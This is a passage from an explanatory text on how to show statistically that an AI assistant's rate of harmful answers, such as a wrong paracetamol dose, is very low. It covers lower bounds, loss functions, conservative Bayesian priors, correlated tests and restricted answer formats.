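| Drawing risky inputs more often (Kim and colleagues) | Answers, and inputs built from known parts | 1 to 17 times, and 156 times in one case | Standard errors mostly around 1% of the estimate |
| Steering the model (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | 10 to 20 times | Close to direct counts for most requests |
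| Reversing fine-tuning (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | About 1,000 judged answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands | 37 of 41 within a factor of three |
| Copying promising partial answers (Liu and colleagues) | Continuing partial answers, and activations for the better grouping | About 2 times in the main example | Spread between runs larger than the estimate |

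A pharmacy that rents its model usually won't have access to the weights or the earlier version. Its supplier could use these methods to compare two versions or find faults to repair.

### Lower bounds that justify only rejection

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the wording failure rate that is certain to hold for one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token and has the probability the model gives that token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that an answer begins with that text. Suppose the assistant begins with "The maximum is" 30% of the time and then writes the incorrect "6 grams" with a probability of 2%. The wording failure rate is then at least 0.6%, because this path alone accounts for that share of all answers.

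The program searches for failing paths and adds up their probabilities. It starts with partial answers that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful text. A poor search finds fewer failures and gives a lower total, but the total can never exceed the true rate. This lower bound has no sampling error, so there is no 5% chance that it is wrong.

The calculation assumes that once a partial answer has failed, nothing that follows can repair it. In the pharmacy example, this assumption would be wrong if the assistant wrote "6 grams, sorry, I mean 4 grams" and the failure rule accepted the correction. The program would then have to follow each path to the end of the answer before counting it.

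If the lower bound on a wording's failure rate is above the level the pharmacy allows for any single wording, the pharmacy can reject the assistant without further testing. To reject the claim about the average, it also needs to know the probability of the wording. If a wording makes up half of the draws, a lower bound of 0.6% means the average failure rate is at least 0.3%. One rare wording seldom raises this minimum enough to reject the claim.

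A small lower bound gives no reason to accept an assistant. Failures may be rare, or the search may have missed them. Even an assistant that always fails would get a lower bound of zero if the search found nothing. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a search of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The binomial upper bound from ordinary answers with the same number of tokens was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher, and the true failure rate could have been anywhere between the two.

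Adding up the probabilities of passing answers would likewise give an upper bound, since the failure rate cannot exceed the remaining probability. This is practical if the assistant can only choose a number of tablets from a short list, because the token probabilities then cover every possible answer. Free text has so many acceptable versions that a search would leave most of the probability unexplored. The tool that Chaudhary and colleagues used for email addresses gave both bounds for each prompt, but they were far apart.

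Even if the pharmacy knew the exact failure rate for each tested wording, it could not rule out a rare group of wordings that always fail. To accept the assistant after testing far fewer than 300,000 wordings, it would have to assume that no such group exists, and it would need to support that assumption with evidence about the system from outside the test.

### Scoring an estimate when the truth is tiny

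Researchers compare these methods by using them to estimate known failure rates and scoring the errors. The usual score, the squared difference between the estimate and the true rate, works badly for tiny rates. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁰, while an estimate of 3 in 100,000 has a squared error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A method that always estimates zero would therefore score better than one that estimates three times the true rate.

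Scores based on ratios avoid this. One of them, the Itakura–Saito loss, compares the true rate p with the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety testing, where an underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake. But an estimate of zero has infinite loss, so a single zero makes a method's average loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to an earlier remedy that adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

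They propose a loss that stays finite:

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. The score is *proper* for every α, meaning a method gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

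Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often a given token would be a language model's top choice on random text. They ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion inputs each to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Two methods that searched for suitable inputs often returned zero. Of two methods that worked on the models' internal activations, the researchers' own was better or tied at α = 1.5, but the other was better at α = 2 because it tended to overestimate.

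The pharmacy would choose a high α, since an overestimate would lead to more testing and an underestimate could harm customers. But a low average loss would not make a method safe for acceptance, because the pharmacy needs to know how often the method's upper limit falls below the true rate. Kim and colleagues checked this for their 99% intervals and reported only results where the intervals contained the true rate 98 to 100% of the time. They could select those results because they had precise reference values for the true rates, which a tester of a new assistant would not have.

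## Using prior evidence about the system

To show a very low failure rate with fewer answers, the pharmacy has to make assumptions about the system. Bayesian statistics can combine these assumptions with test results. The tester starts from a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Unlike a 95% confidence level, the outcome is a probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the threshold.

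In the earlier example of a thousand systems, the counts of good and bad systems served as the prior. The pharmacy has one assistant and no such counts, so its prior has to come from somebody's judgement.

### The beta prior

The prior for a failure rate p is often a *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After x failures in n answers, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x.

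Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally probable. After n answers without a failure,

P(p < θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹.

For a threshold of 1%, this probability reaches 95% after 298 answers, one fewer than in the zero-failure test. More optimistic priors need fewer:

| Prior | Probability before the test that p is below 1% | Answers without a failure needed for 95% |
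|---|---|---|
| Uniform: a = 1, b = 1 | 1% | 298 |
| Jeffreys: a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 6% | 191 |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 63% | 199 |
| a = 1, b = 200 | 87% | 99 |
| a = 1, b = 299 | 95% | 0 |

Raising b from 1 to 100 has the same effect as adding 99 passes that nobody observed to the data. In the last row, the prior alone supports the claim.

Statisticians express ignorance with either the uniform or the Jeffreys prior, but the test needs 107 fewer answers with the Jeffreys prior. The choice matters a great deal when the test produces no failures, though with many failures the two priors would lead to nearly the same posterior.

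Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a starker example. A program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, so the test adds only four percentage points.

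### Stating only a few beliefs

An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below 0.1%, but is unlikely to have grounds for assigning a probability to every possible range of rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a complete prior therefore adds unjustified assumptions. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method developed for safety-critical software such as reactor protection systems. The assessor states only a few beliefs. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the claim the lowest probability.

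Suppose the assessor believes with probability γ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, which is stricter than the threshold θ. If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole of γ exactly at ε, where a good system is least likely to pass every time. It puts the remaining 1 − γ at the threshold, where a bad system is most likely to pass. The probability that the system meets the threshold is then at least

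γ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [γ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − γ)(1 − θ)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A company aims for cars that are a hundred times safer, and an assessor wants to be 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the company has met its goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must roughly double, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The classical zero-failure test takes 275 million miles.

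For the pharmacy, with a goal of 0.1% and a threshold of 1%, a 90% prior belief that the assistant meets the goal reduces the test from the classical 299 answers to 83. A 50% belief increases it to 326. The method saves answers only if the prior belief is at least 56%. The pharmacy should record its prior belief and the reasons for it before testing, because after 83 passes it would be easy to justify a belief of 90%.

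Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the number of answers needed. Zhao and colleagues also have the assessor state the lowest possible failure rate. If the pharmacy sets this at one in a million, the least favourable prior after a failure assigns that rate to the good assistants, because at that rate they would almost never have produced the failure. The pharmacy then needs 992 answers instead of 83.

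No number of passes can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal. The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the least favourable prior for the probability that the next m uses all succeed, and it differs from the prior above. A tester who takes a prior that is cautious for one claim and reuses it for another may therefore get an optimistic answer.

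### When a long run of passes lowers confidence

All of this assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. They model a series of tests using the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ = p, the tests are independent, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so they all pass with probability 1 − p, however many there are.

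The assessor states a probability φ that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that λ is greater than p. The least favourable prior assigns probability φ to a system at the threshold with λ = 1. At the pharmacy's 1% threshold, such a system has a 99% chance of passing a test of any length.

Suppose the pharmacy is 90% sure that the assistant is good and puts φ at 1%. The table gives the lowest probability that the failure rate is below 1%:

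| Answers without a failure | No doubt about independence; good means failing at most 0.1% of the time | 1% doubt; good means failing at most 0.1% of the time | 1% doubt; good means never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 299 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

In the middle column, confidence rises at first and then falls sharply. An assistant that fails once in a thousand answers has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. Correlation between the tests explains passing them all much better, even though it seemed improbable at the start. The tests might be correlated because the judge misses every failure or because the generator produces only easy wordings.

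The collapse occurs partly because the method uses the least favourable prior, which excludes assistants that are much better than the goal. But the effect can be large. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. The 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.0047% if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but 10% if the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation.

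The last column differs because a fault-free system passes every test with certainty, so a long run of passes never counts against it. Confidence rises towards

γ / [γ + (1 − θ)φ],

which is 98.9% here. It can't go higher, because a perfect system and a perfectly correlated test produce the same results. Oddly, a few isolated failures can help in the other cases. They rule out λ = 1, after which enough further passes can bring confidence close to certainty.

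Very similar paraphrases create the same problem. If a faulty generator reuses one seed question, 10,000 wordings may behave almost like one, and they may all pass even though the assistant fails on other seeds. The design effect corrects for a known correlation, but here the pharmacy doubts whether its tests are independent at all. Salako and Zhao's model fits paraphrases only loosely, because it links each test to the one just before it, and similar wordings may be scattered throughout the sequence.

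More wordings from the same generator would not resolve the doubt. The pharmacy can reduce φ by confirming that each wording came from a separate call with a new random seed, checking how often each seed question was used, and planting known failures to see whether the judge catches them.

### The 1993 argument about the limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. They showed that, under one prior meant to express ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. The uniform prior gives the pharmacy a similar result. After n passes, the next m answers all pass with probability

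(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 299 passes, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 customers all get an acceptable answer. The pharmacy needs about a million passes for a 50% chance that the next million customers all get one.

The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Repeatedly testing and repairing the software would not help, because the last few faults appear so rarely that finding them also takes too long.

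They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. The pharmacy's assistant is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, since many copies can answer test questions at the same time. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important. For language models, the corresponding doubts are about the wordings and the judge.

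The usual reply to the 1993 argument is that testers can combine tests with independent evidence. If the pharmacy is already 90% sure that its assistant never fails on this request, then under conservative Bayesian inference it needs about 75,000 passes, instead of 300,000, to conclude with 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it is only 50% sure, it still needs about 294,000.

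Littlewood and Strigini had already considered this reply in 1993 and expected only a modest gain. In 2011 they added that good development practice is evidence that software contains no faults, not that it achieves a particular failure rate above zero. Such evidence is valuable for a system in long use, because a 90% probability of being fault-free implies at least a 90% chance of no failures in a million requests. A tester starting from the uniform prior would need about nine million passes to reach the same 90% chance. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

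### What could count as evidence for a language model

**Earlier versions.** An old version's record helps only if the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further testing a new version needs when the old one has already driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The same formula gives the pharmacy's figures after an old version has passed 83 times:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality | Further answers without a failure |
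|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 24 |
| 80% | 170 million | 218 |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version had met the goal but has only the weaker comparison for the new one. An unexplained update from a supplier hardly justifies even 80% confidence, since a change of model can greatly raise an error rate, as in the case cited earlier.

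**Similar requests.** Suppose the assistant has met a strict goal on 19 other dose questions, and we knew nothing beforehand about how often it would. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for a development method's record then gives a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, that the assistant also meets the goal for paracetamol. This assumes that all twenty requests are draws from one population, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Paracetamol might differ from the other medicines because online sources mix British and American limits.

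Hierarchical models make a similar assumption less rigidly. They estimate each subject's reliability partly from its own results and partly from the others'. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine such a model with a range of priors and compare it with HiBayES, a method that pools results across subjects using a single prior. Pooling is risky if one subject differs from the rest, as paracetamol did in the earlier example of twenty dose questions.

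The pharmacy could add a filter that blocks any answer stating a maximum above 4 grams. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the filter misses 1% of wrong answers, multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but this is correct only if the filter misses 1% of this assistant's mistakes. Half of those mistakes might take the form "two 500 mg tablets, up to six times a day", which contains no number above the limit. If the filter misses all of those, the combined failure rate is at least 0.5%, which is 50 times higher.

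Butler and Finelli make this objection to systems that run several versions of a program and compare their outputs. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The pharmacy should therefore test the assistant and filter together. The filter can still support a prior belief if it is simple enough for engineers to verify separately. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying confidence in a car's safety systems this way.

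The strongest evidence would come from restricting the answer format so that the model can't write the dose. The model could select from replies written by a pharmacist, and the software would display the selected reply word for word. People can read every reply and check the small program that displays them.

### Whether an assistant could be fault-free

Salako and Zhao accept that a simple reactor protection system might contain no faults, but they don't accept this for software that relies on machine learning for a task as complex as driving. An assistant that writes free text is more like the driving software, because ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so a wrong dose always has some chance of appearing. Software can exclude improbable tokens, but a rare wording of the prompt might still make the wrong dose probable.

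One argument for the label is that a tiny failure rate can have the same effect as a rate of zero. An assistant that fails once in a billion answers has a 99.97% chance of passing 300,000 tests, so the pharmacy can treat it as fault-free for that test. Another is that the task is far simpler than driving.

But the pharmacy would need grounds for being, say, 90% sure that the rate is so low. Neither the easiness of the question nor a good record on a few thousand wordings provides those grounds. For free text, the pharmacy should not assume that the assistant may be fault-free.

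The assumption can be reasonable for a restricted format, depending on the replies. If one reply says "eight tablets" for the 500 mg strength and another says "four tablets" for the 1 g strength, a model that picks the wrong one can still double the dose. The pharmacy could instead allow only two replies. One would give the limit as 4 grams in 24 hours and list the number of tablets for each strength, and the other would refer the customer to the pharmacist. Neither reply can break the failure rule, whatever the customer types, so the only remaining doubt is whether the software displays them correctly. The separate claim about usefulness still needs an ordinary test to measure how often the model refers customers unnecessarily.
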